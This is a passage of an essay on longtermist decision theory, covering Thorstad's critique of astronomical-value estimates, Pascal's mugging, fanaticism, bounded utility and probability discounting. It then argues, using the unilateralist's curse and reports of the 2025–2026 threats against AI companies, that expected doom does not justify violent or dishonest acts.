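Ord suggests that a one-in-a-million chance would be enough. But that chance would reduce Bostrom's 100 million lives to 100, only slightly more than the 80 saved among people alive today. Ord's best guess is much higher than one in a million, and a 1% chance would give a million lives.

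**Background risk.** Preventing one catastrophe achieves less if another is likely to follow. Thorstad's example is a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. For one of their three estimates of the biological risk, the cost of each year of life saved changes like this:

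| | Total risk 1% per century | Total risk 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18–50 | $18–50 |
| Allowing for other dangers | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 |
| Also cutting biological risk in this century only | $1,800–5,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

For comparison, Thorstad puts the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life.

Ord replies that assuming risk stays high would be more contentious than assuming humanity lasts as long as a typical species. Even a 1-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would add 1.25 million years to humanity's expected lifespan, more than the one million years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed in total. Someone then asked him why high risk was the more contentious assumption, and called this the main point of disagreement.

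Ord was more interested in a point that Thorstad makes in a footnote. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the level of risk and the size of the future separately and multiply them, although risky futures tend to be short. Suppose we are equally likely to face a 0.1% risk to a future worth 1 or a 0.001% risk to a future worth 100. Multiplying the average risk by the average value gives a loss about 25 times larger than calculating the loss in each case and averaging the two.

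Bostrom counts the lives the Earth could support, but demographers try to forecast how many people will actually live. The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and now has about 2.3. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if this number falls to 1.66 and stays there, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ cut in risk would then save about 300 future lives instead of 100 million.

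Settling other planets wouldn't remove the problem. In a model by Christian Tarsney, humanity spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, and safety work beats global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers instead take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on, as Thorstad assumes, the risk has to be below about 0.15%.

A commenter on *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David Thorstad* (2025) doubted that low fertility would last, because groups with more children will make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad had already answered that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children don't reliably copy their parents' family size. Ord accepts that permanent population decline should be one of the scenarios considered, but thinks it would barely change the average number of future lives. If there were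 a 99% chance of 30 billion future lives and a 1% chance of 10¹⁶, the average would still be about 10¹⁴. He suggests that Thorstad might do better to accept the averages and question whether people should base their choices on them.

In the same thread, another commenter defended the importance of the far future by citing asteroid monitoring, which is cheap and fairly predictable. Others replied that this example does little to support AI safety work, where people can't agree on which projects reduce the risk.

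### How many zeros an argument can lose

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replied more generally that even a 1% chance of enormous stakes makes them enormous in expectation. Thorstad quotes this reply in his 2025 essay, and it is similar to his own concession about the time of perils.

Thorstad answers that the 1% needs an argument. Anyone can name a scenario with huge stakes, such as a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever, and most such scenarios deserve almost no probability. Chappell's safe future requires risk to be high now, to fall within a few centuries, to fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and to stay low for a million years or longer. Chappell replies that he was using 1% to illustrate how expected value works, and that the carol scenario is far less credible than a safe future. If each of Thorstad's four conditions had a 30% chance given the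 ones before it, all four together would have a 0.8% chance, so 1% isn't absurd, although the 30% is also a guess.

Thorstad also warns that each appeal to a small chance makes the work less valuable, and that people who make a dozen such appeals will run out of zeros. This is true of Bostrom's conservative figure, since three independent factors of 1% would reduce its 100 million lives to 100, close to the 80 present lives. With the figure of 10⁵², it would take 21 such factors to bring the value of the same 10⁻⁸ cut down to 100 lives. To rebut that figure within expected-value reasoning, Thorstad would have to show that a future of that size is extraordinarily improbable. The estimate of 80 lives is unaffected, because it depends only on how much the work reduces the risk to people already alive.

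## Should very small probabilities count in full?

Ord suggested that Thorstad accept the astronomical averages and question whether people should base their choices on them. That would mean giving up expected value as a decision rule, at least for tiny chances. Under expected value, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize is worth a trillionth as much as the prize, however large the prize. Philosophers have proposed several replacements for this rule, but all of them have strange consequences too.

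### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky described the best-known problem for the rule in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. As Kosonen retells it in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), a stranger asks for a small amount of money and promises to repay it by magic with a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in the Seventh Dimension. He is almost certainly lying, but if the chance that he is honest is one in a quadrillion, paying him is worth 1,000 happy days in expectation. If his victim thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more days.

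Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs anything on Earth. The mugger offers only finite rewards, so objecting to infinite rewards doesn't resolve the problem.

A natural reply is that bigger promises are less believable. If the chance that the stranger can deliver *N* happy days is never more than 1 in 100*N*, no promise has an expected value above a hundredth of a happy day. But this requires the chance to fall as fast as the promise grows, and it isn't obvious that the stranger is ten times less likely to be able to deliver 10¹⁹ days than 10¹⁸.

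Another reply is that maximising expected value works best in the long run, because good and bad luck even out over many bets. Kosonen tests this with a story in which Satan offers humanity a coin toss every fifty years. If the coin lands heads, he will create an unimaginable number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer terribly for the next fifty years. The coin is so biased that even 20 million tosses will almost certainly never produce heads. If the prize is large enough, people who maximise expected value accept every time and almost certainly get a billion years of torture and no happy planets, so the long-run argument is a reason to refuse.

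*Fanaticism* is the view that any sure good, however great, is worse than a tiny chance of some large enough good. Harris, in *Summary*, describes a donor with £1,500 who can either buy mosquito nets, which will probably save a life, or fund computer simulations of brains, which could let valuable life continue indefinitely but are probably physically impossible. A fanatic funds the simulations if they would create enough value.

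### The devil's 50,000 trades

There is a strong argument for fanaticism, even though it sounds absurd. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and its probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and its owner dies that night.

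The argument has four steps:

1. However good a ticket is, some larger prize is worth a 0.1% cut in the chance of winning.
2. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
3. Enough cuts of 0.1% will bring the chance below any level one cares to name.
4. So for any sure good and any tiny chance, some prize is large enough to make the tiny chance better.

The third step is arithmetic, so avoiding the conclusion means rejecting one of the first two. If we reject the second, someone can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. She will then pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with, but less money.

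Beckstead and Thomas call people who reject the first step *timid*. At some point, a timid person must say that no increase in the prize would make up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. This can happen even with prizes of ordinary size. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new version saves 10,000 instead, except that 1% of wins are faulty and save only 999. This looks like a clear improvement. Each further round multiplies the main prize by ten and subtracts one life from the faulty case. After 1,000 rounds in all, the faulty case saves nobody, and the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people. Someone who won't trade a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people for this has to reject one of the improvements.

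### Ancient Egypt and the St Petersburg game

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) also argues that people who reject fanaticism have to let remote events affect their choices. Suppose a donor thinks the total value of the world has an upper limit. How much good she can do depends on how close the world is to that limit, so she might need to know how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt before deciding where to give. She may even choose the safe option while ignorant of the past, despite knowing that she would choose the long shot whatever she learned about it.

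Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines this argument and a similar one by Beckstead and Thomas. Both rely on the idea that things nobody can affect shouldn't change how we rank our options. This idea resembles the sure-thing principle and seems hard to deny, but its most general form is inconsistent with stochastic dominance when values have no limit, as Kosonen explains. A narrower form is consistent with dominance and still leads to fanaticism, so anyone who relies on it has to explain why it is right when the general form is wrong.

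Fanatics have trouble with a different kind of dominance. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. She wins 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), so the total is infinite and the game is better than any prize she can win. Whatever she wins, she would swap it for another play, even though the second play is no better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatic, even one who doesn't maximise expected value, faces a game like this.

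They also show that a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. She would then have to judge AI safety work mainly by whether it made infinite rewards more likely, and use the number of lives saved only to break ties. Few people who work on AI risk think like this. But Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can consistently satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality.

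### Putting a limit on value

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is *bounded utility*, which puts a ceiling on the value of outcomes. The devil's trades stop being attractive once the prize is close to the ceiling. Suppose a donor's ceiling is the value of a trillion happy lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ can't be worth more to her than 10,000 lives, even if the future would otherwise contain 10⁵² people. Without the ceiling, the same reduction would be worth 10⁴⁴ lives.

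Buchak's theory lets people give less weight to unlikely benefits, but this alone doesn't prevent a tiny chance of a huge prize from outweighing everything else. As long as the chance has some weight, a large enough prize will make up for how unlikely it is.

A ceiling makes people extremely cautious once they are near it. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life would bring someone very close to her ceiling. She can choose between two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives her 10¹⁰ happy years and tails gives her an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails gives her an hour and one second of misery. She picks the first to avoid an extra second of misery.

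A ceiling on value doesn't eliminate long shots either. The historians of a utopia might be nearly certain that the past was wonderful too. If they are right, the world is already close to the ceiling, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. If a wild conspiracy theory is true and the past was terrible, helping even a few people adds more. The utopians might therefore do better to bet on the conspiracy theory.

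Kosonen also objects to adding up the value of happy lives and capping the total. Someone who does this will sometimes choose an option that is better for nobody and worse for some people. Suppose a million people can each have 10 extra happy years, or toss a single coin that gives them all 22 years or none. Each person would prefer the coin toss, which gives 11 years on average. A planner who is already near her cap at ten million happy years would still choose the guaranteed 10 years for everyone.

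### Ignoring small chances

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that people treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of this view, but there is no agreed threshold below which a probability should be ignored. Thorstad lists proposals of about one in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, one in a million from the mathematician Émile Borel, and one in two quadrillion from Monton.

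The simplest way to discount small probabilities is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, but this makes decisions depend on how the outcomes are described. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and each wins a different prize. Every prize has a one-in-a-million chance, so someone who ignores chances below one in 100,000 thinks a ticket is worthless, even though she is certain to win something. If she instead counts all the prizes as the single outcome "winning something", she no longer ignores them.

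Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, *tail discounting*. One ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at the extreme ends, except to break ties, rather than ignoring every unlikely outcome. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, one ignores the best outcomes whose combined probability is below that, and likewise the worst. In the lottery with a million prizes, this removes only about ten prizes at each end, so the rest still count.

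This still gives strange results near the threshold. A chance just below the threshold of saving 10⁸⁰ people is worth less than a chance just above it of saving one person. It also allows fanaticism just above the threshold. If value has no limit, a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a large enough prize is better than any sure good.

Kosonen thinks the hardest problem for discounters is a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look attractive but lead to a certain loss. Suppose Anna ignores chances below one in 100,000. She prefers a two-in-100,000 chance of saving a million people, worth 20 lives in expectation, to saving one person for certain. Now suppose there is only a 40% chance that she will be able to help. The long shot then has a 0.8-in-100,000 chance of success, so she ignores it and prefers the single rescue. If she starts with the long shot, she pays a dollar to swap it for the single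 rescue. If she then learns that she can help, she pays another dollar to swap back, and has spent two dollars to get what she already had. If she learns that she can't help, she has lost one dollar for nothing.

Anna could avoid this by sticking to a plan, or by refusing trades she expects to reverse. But she would then have to follow a plan that no longer seems best to her, a difficulty that people with Allais's preferences also face.

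### When the future has no expected value

The argument so far assumes that the future has an expected value, however large, but Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that it may not have one.

His simplest example is the Pasadena game, in which a player again tosses a coin until it lands heads. She gains 2 units if this happens on the first toss, loses 2 if it happens on the second, gains 8/3 on the third, loses 4 on the fourth and so on. Multiplying each result by its probability gives:

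1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The series adds up to about 0.69 in this order. If she takes two losses after each gain (1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …), it adds up to about 0.35. She can get any total by choosing the right order. Since nothing in the game determines the order, the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson thinks the far future may be similar. He supposes that people spread to many settlements in space, and that the expansion of the universe eventually carries these so far apart that a disaster in one can't affect the others. Each settlement may die out or found new ones, and as their number grows, they become less likely to all die out. Life in them could be good or terrible, and his simplified model treats these as equally likely. Extremely large futures are unlikely, but their probability falls so slowly with size that the good ones contribute infinity to the average and the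 bad ones contribute minus infinity. The sum of these is undefined, so the average has no definite value.

Someone who doubts the model still has the problem if they give it even a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, because the expected value of the whole future is then undefined, and so is the expected value of every act. A person who counts all lives equally, adds them up and relies only on expected value can't say that preventing extinction is better than causing it, or that buying mosquito nets is better than burning the money. Settlements may have to stop multiplying eventually, but Wilkinson replies that we don't know that they do.

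A ceiling or tail discounting avoids this problem by limiting or ignoring the extreme futures that cause it. Wilkinson prefers to keep counting value in proportion to its probability. He finds that many existing extensions of expected value still can't compare our options, but describes a stronger one that might. Anyone who multiplies 10⁵⁰ future lives by a small probability therefore relies on an extension of this kind, or on some reason to rule out much larger futures.

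### A small share in a large effect

A rule for ignoring small chances can also lead people to abandon projects that are very likely to matter. Suppose 10,000 people could each add one in a million to humanity's chance of survival. If each of them ignores chances below one in 100,000, none of them will act, and humanity's chance of survival will be one percentage point lower than if they all had.

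That result depends on what exactly they ignore. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of survival without one of these people, and a 10.0001% chance with her. If she asks how likely she is to make the difference herself, the answer is one in a million, so she stays at home. With tail discounting, she asks how likely survival is. It is far above the threshold both times, so her contribution counts in full:

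| Rule, with a threshold of one in 100,000 | Raising survival from 10% to 10.0001% | Raising survival from zero to one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Counts in full | Counts in full |
| Ignore small chances of making the difference | Ignored | Ignored |
| Tail discounting | Counts in full | Ignored, except to break ties |

The project in the last column is a long shot as a whole. Tail discounting distinguishes it from a small contribution to something that could well succeed, which is probably what most people want from such a rule.

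Tail discounting still has a problem if humanity has no chance of survival without the 10,000 people. The first ten people together raise the chance no higher than the threshold, so their work counts only as a tie-breaker. The eleventh person's work counts, as long as she knows the first ten will turn up. Each person should therefore go if she expects the others to go, and otherwise stay at home.

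Kosonen considers asking whether the group as a whole has a large enough chance of making a difference. All 10,000 people would then go. But it is hard to say which group someone belongs to. Suppose 20 million people each meet a different mugger, and each mugger has an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of being honest. The chance that at least one mugger is honest is two in 100,000. If the victims count as a group, they can't ignore that chance, and each may have to pay.

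### The wish to make a difference

Many people want to do good *themselves*, and would be disappointed to spend their lives on a project that made no difference. They might prefer a job that is certain to help a few people to one with a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone. In 2022, Hilary Greaves and her co-authors argued against this attitude, on the grounds that someone who is cautious about the size of her own contribution can choose what is worse for the world.

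Suppose a coin toss decides whether another rescuer saves nobody (heads) or ten people (tails). Maya can save ten more people either way. Or she can do something that saves 21 people if the coin lands heads and nobody if it lands tails:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Saved in total if Maya takes the sure option | 10 | 20 |
| Saved in total if she takes the risky option | 21 | 10 |

If Maya wants to be sure of making a difference, she takes the sure option, which gives equal chances of 10 or 20 people surviving. The risky option gives equal chances of 10 or 21. It stochastically dominates the sure option, so nobody who cares only about how many people survive should choose the sure one.

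The 10,000 people who stay at home make a similar mistake if each finds a job that is certain to help someone. Unless those jobs together do more good than adding a percentage point to humanity's chance of survival, the world is worse off than if all 10,000 had worked on safety. Maya may still have good reasons to want visible results, for example because they help her notice when her work isn't helping. But those reasons concern learning and motivation, and they don't make her contribution more valuable to the people she saves.

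### Is AI safety a tiny chance?

Yudkowsky, who invented Pascal's mugging, denies that his own work is an example of it. His objection to multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes applies to whole projects. He argues that if a project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, people should be able to find another with a larger chance of an equally large effect. One more dollar raises the probability of success by only a tiny amount, but that is true of any large effort. He would call his work a Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny chance of working and people used the size of the prize to shut down discussion of the alternatives.

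One reader of his April 2022 post thought that a person with no real hope of success would do better to spend the remaining time on other things of value. A MIRI staff member replied that anyone's experiences over the next few decades count for very little compared with the long-term future. This reply confused another reader, because it looked like the kind of reasoning that people at MIRI had been arguing against.

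The staff member answered by separating two questions. The first is how to compare ways of saving the world, where he said people should prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance to a one-in-a-million chance. The second is whether to give up and spend the last few years doing sudoku and watching Netflix. He agreed that some odds would be low enough to justify giving up. If hard work could raise humanity's chance from one in 10^(10¹⁰⁰) to five times that, it obviously wouldn't be worth it. But he thought that odds as bad as one in 100 were still much too good for humanity to give up.

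This is a reasonable answer, though it doesn't give a threshold. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky's apparent odds might already be too low, and said he might have given up on alignment research if he faced them. Yudkowsky gave a reporter a figure that leaves about a 0.5% chance of survival, which is far above every threshold Thorstad lists. A chance of one in 10,000 would also be above them. But if the "0%" in the April post meant one in a trillion, the whole route to survival would have a tiny chance of working, and the work would be close to a Pascal's wager by Yudkowsky's own test.

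Greaves and MacAskill similarly point out that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, even though the risk of dying is only about one in a million. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety could provide at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, which is ten times that probability.

Thorstad replies that astronomical value also depends on his other conditions for a long and safe future. A probability of one in 100,000 would have to be multiplied by 1% six times to fall below even Monton's threshold. In *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney reaches the related conclusion that, on some plausible views of the world, the claim that improving the far future does more good than helping people now depends heavily on minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs. Someone who rejects fanaticism could therefore keep the case for AI safety based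 on people alive today and drop the one based on 10⁵² future lives.

### How likely a vast future has to be

Thorstad and Chappell disagree about how to assign the small probabilities. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, supports his claim about a 1% chance by warning against calculating from only the most likely model of the future. Suppose safety work is worth 1 unit in a model with a 99% chance of being right, and a million units in a model with a 1% chance. Its expected value is then about 10,001 units, nearly all of it from the unlikely model.

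Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and Thorstad doesn't dispute it. Thorstad asks for an argument behind the 1% because he objects to what he calls the *nontrivial probability gambit*, in which people give a doubtful claim a small but useful probability without new evidence. He thinks such claims should start with extremely low probabilities, because most of the countless competing claims about the far future must be false.

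Chappell replies that Thorstad can't assume his own starting point is right and leave everyone else to prove him wrong. Chappell himself gives the promises of Pascal's muggers negligible credibility, but he finds a long and safe future much more believable than magic. That distinction is sensible, since many people want to avoid disasters and will work to make the future safer, but it doesn't show whether the chance of such a future is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

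Uncertainty about fanaticism raises the same kind of problem. Beckstead and Thomas show that if people handle uncertainty between moral theories by maximising expected utility, any confidence in fanaticism will make them act as fanatics. A donor who is 99% sure that fanaticism is wrong would therefore still act as a fanatic unless she handled her doubts in some other way.

A commenter on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* argued that Chappell's side could be overconfident too, because anyone who gives humanity a reasonable chance of lasting for millions of centuries must think that extinction in almost any particular later century is extremely unlikely. The commenter withdrew the objection after realising that the risk in century *N* only has to fall as fast as 1/*N* for the expected length of the future to be infinite.

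He may have conceded too much. If humanity reaches its hundredth century and the risk falls at that rate afterwards, its chance of lasting until century *M* is 100/*M*. The expected number of further centuries does grow without limit, but very slowly. Over the next billion years it is only about 1,150, compared with the ten million that Bostrom assumed. The risk would have to fall considerably faster for the expected number to approach Bostrom's figure.

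## Does near-certain disaster justify drastic or dishonest acts?

Someone who decides that a small chance of survival is worth working for still has to ask what she may do to raise it. A *drastic* act, as the term is used here, is one that breaks the law or an ordinary moral rule, or puts other people in serious danger, in the hope of preventing doom. The scheme-holder's "we're all dead anyways" seems to excuse drastic acts as easily as it excuses his scheme, because if everyone is going to die, a gamble might save the world and can't make things worse.

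The argument has some force. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and a gamble would raise that to 50% one time in twenty and cut it to zero the other nineteen. The gamble raises the overall chance to 2.5%. It usually makes things worse, but humanity has only one percentage point to lose. If humanity started with a 40% chance, the same gamble would cut it to 2.5%.

Ice hockey teams use this reasoning harmlessly. A team that is a goal behind with a few minutes left will often replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. Say this raises its chance of equalising from 6% to 15% but makes it much more likely to concede into the empty net. The swap makes sense because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one, though it might not in a tournament that breaks ties by goal difference. The coach can see the score and the time left on the scoreboard, and everyone who stands to lose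 agreed to play.

War is different because a leader can gamble with his soldiers' lives. In 1994 the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke analysed leaders who keep fighting a losing war because peace would end their careers, and called this *gambling for resurrection*. Suppose that fighting on would kill 50,000 people and has a 10% chance of a victory that would keep the leader in office. He would certainly lose his job if he made peace, so he has nothing left to lose and keeps fighting.

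A person who expects doom can make the same mistake without being selfish, by assuming that everyone else's prospects are as hopeless as she thinks hers are. People who think doom is unlikely have a lot to lose from her gamble, and even if she is right, everyone still has the years before the disaster to lose.

### Most of what can be lost is in the hopeful worlds

The argument can fail even by the pessimist's own figures. Suppose she gives 90% probability to a gloomy view, on which humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and 10% to a hopeful view, on which it has a 60% chance. A drastic act would double the chance of survival if the gloomy view is right, but it would disrupt efforts that were going fairly well if the hopeful view is right.

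| | Gloomy view | Hopeful view | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the view | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Survival without the act | 1% | 60% | 6.9% |
| Survival with the act | 2% | 45% | 6.3% |

The act lowers humanity's overall chance of survival, even though it helps if the view she thinks is nine times as likely is correct. It raises that chance by one percentage point if the gloomy view is right and lowers it by 15 points if the hopeful view is right. Weighted by the probability of each view, the gain is 0.9 points and the loss is 1.5. About 87% of humanity's total chance comes from the possibility that the hopeful view is right, so a reckless act can do the most damage in that case.

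If she were 99% sure of the gloomy view, the act would raise the overall chance of survival from about 1.6% to 2.4%. But she would have to be more than 93.75% sure for the act to be worth it, so the decision depends on whether she is 90% or 95% sure, and hardly anyone can judge their own confidence that finely. The doubling is also her own estimate, and people tend to overrate their schemes. If the act would raise survival only from 1% to 1.5%, she would need to be about 97% sure.

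### The unilateralist's curse

Often many people could take the same drastic step, and each decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that harmful acts then happen too often, even if everyone means well and nobody's judgement is biased. They imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one disagrees and goes ahead. Whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic estimate of the act's value, which is usually too high when many people make estimates.

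One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 he did, expecting that a few would do little harm. Rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the model, each of *N* people estimates the value of an act with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful act for a good one, the chance that somebody carries it out is:

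1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

For an act with a true value of −1, and errors with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16%. The danger grows quickly with the number of people:

| People able to act | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody does | 16% | 29% | 49.9% | 58% | 82% | 97% |

(Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance passes 50% with four people, but their formula puts it just below.)

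In a large group, one person may take a terrible action that almost everyone else would reject. If the action's true value is −3, only about one person in 740 will think it is a good idea, but among 1,000 people who judge independently, there is a 74% chance that at least one will. People who read the same forums will share many of their errors, so a lone dissenter is less likely, but checking with one another is also less useful.

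A person can allow for the curse by considering what other people's inaction suggests about the act's value. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if acts are as likely to be good as bad, each of four people should act only when her estimate is above 1. For the act worth −1, this rule cuts the chance that somebody acts from 49.9% to about 9%. Somebody would still carry out an act worth +1 in 94% of cases, so the extra caution would rarely prevent it.

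Most people can't do this calculation in real life. Bostrom and colleagues suggest simpler rules, such as obeying the law, holding a vote among those who could act, or imagining how such a vote would go. Someone who follows these rules can still believe the majority is wrong. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the next February, where they agreed on guidelines.

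The curse also affects people who can block something. A treaty that needs every country's signature fails if one government misjudges it. A pessimist who sabotages someone else's safety plan because she thinks it is hopeless may be making the same error.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that mavericks have a better historical record than this suggests, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues partly concede the point. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that an imaginary vote could include the public, who might have sided with Ellsberg. His case also gives little support to coercion or deceit, because he gave people information and let them decide what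 to do about it, whereas coercion and deceit take that decision away.

### Yudkowsky on lying and breaking rules

In the April 2022 post, Yudkowsky's questioner suggests telling everyone that there is plenty of hope, which would keep the public calm and bring his faction more money from its supporters. Yudkowsky answers that if good people lie, their words stop carrying information, and they can no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. He expects survival to depend on an unforeseen opportunity that people have to act on together, and those who had been lying until then would need others to believe them immediately.

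Suppose there is a 4% chance of such an opening. An honest group has an 80% chance of being believed when it comes and a 50% chance of having the resources to use it, so it adds 1.6 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. Lying to donors raises the group's chance of having the resources to 70%, but enough of the lies come out to cut its chance of being believed to 40%. The group then adds only 1.1 points. The same calculation applies to a campaigner who exaggerates the danger to get attention.

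Yudkowsky thinks many people who try to reason from consequences consider too few of them. They notice that robbing a bank would help the poor people who got the money, but overlook the insurance costs, the chance of getting caught and the harm to a society in which nobody's savings are safe. He advises anyone who doesn't think of such consequences unprompted to stop calculating and rely on an ordinary sense of right and wrong.

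He also argues, contrary to the nothing-to-lose argument, that his pessimism makes him a relatively safe person to be near: "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." The logistic curve supports this, because near the bottom even a lie that doubled the odds of survival would add very little to them, but it would wrong the people who believed it just as much as it would at higher odds.

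Ladish, who prefers the slogan "playing to outs", agrees that it does not justify crazy or violent plans, because most of them are unlikely to work.

### If a drastic act would work

These arguments mostly depend on the claim that the act would fail. Yudkowsky even wrote in 2022 that he would consider an extreme, unethical act only if it "would really actually save the world". This seems to leave open whether an act that would work is justified.

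After an attack on the home of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, Yudkowsky (2026) argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that unlawful violence cannot prevent extinction from AI. He says a ban on superhuman AI has to hold everywhere, because a system built in one country could kill people in all the others. If one executive tried to stop, his company would replace him, and if one company closed, its researchers would move to another. Shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity. Yudkowsky compares the desperate attacker to a parent who kills puppies because a child has cancer. Killing puppies doesn't treat cancer, however certain the parent is of the diagnosis.

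He adds that nonviolent movements succeed more often, at least in countries with working police forces. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* had reviewed the research on protests and was 90% confident that peaceful ones work and 80% confident that violent ones don't. The commenter cited a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments in which people read about protests. Nonviolent protest improved readers' opinion of the cause by a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest had no clear effect. Another commenter replied that such experiments miss the effects of intimidation, that successful movements tend to play down their own violence afterwards, and that few researchers would want to publish the opposite finding.

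The evidence favours peaceful protest, but it doesn't prove that violence never works. So someone who objects to violence only because it fails could, in principle, lose their reason to object.

*Deontology*, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they lead to, doesn't have this weakness. On this view, people have a right not to be attacked or deceived, and they keep that right whatever someone else predicts. The rule doesn't depend on p(doom), so it is as strict at 99% as at 10%. Zvi takes this position in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, saying that violence would be immoral "even if it were effective". He explains that people who worry about AI talk so much about whether violence works only because nearly all of them already agree that it is wrong. According to one commenter, Yudkowsky denied having said that terrorism would be worth it if it worked, and pointed to his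 old essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)".

Some deontologists accept that a rule can give way when enough lives depend on it, and human extinction would pass almost any such threshold. But they would still need good grounds for thinking that the act would prevent extinction and that nothing milder could. A person with a long-shot plan has neither. She also has to allow for self-deception, the theme of Yudkowsky's essay. Suppose that, of every 1,000 occasions when someone considers a terrible act to save the world, the act would work on one. A very good judge recognises that one and is fooled by only 2% of the others, so she will be convinced about 21 times and right once. Someone who asks "What if it would work?" is assuming knowledge that nobody in her position could have. A firm rule against such acts protects everyone else from the twenty that she would wrongly believe justified.

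Yudkowsky does support force by states to enforce an international treaty against building superhuman AI. As a last resort, they would destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons. He thinks this differs from private violence because people can learn what the law forbids, predict the penalty and avoid it. One commenter objected that states can also be capricious, and another asked what people should do if the authorities refuse to act. Even a predictable strike on a nuclear-armed country could do its worst damage in the hopeful worlds, much like the drastic act in the table. Yudkowsky doubts that such a country would retaliate with nuclear weapons, and wants the threat to be so clear in advance that nobody has to carry it out.

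### Threats and attacks in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a forum post, reproduces a statement by Stop AI, a group that wants to end the development of advanced AI. Stop AI had lost touch with a man it feared might be a danger to himself or others. It knew of no specific threat but alerted security staff at the major AI companies and made its warning public. It also told the man that it cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he could still turn back.

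On 10 April 2026 somebody threw an incendiary device at Altman's home. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development until safety catches up, condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). It also disclosed that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years. PauseAI and Stop AI both said that he had never been a member, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, called the attack "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

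Duffy (2026) reported in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that the man had earlier asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group told him it would, and he stopped posting. The group had also removed its co-founders the year before over provocative statements about violence. The man's lawyer said he was having a mental health crisis at the time of the attack, so the case is little evidence of how the nothing-to-lose argument affects people in general.

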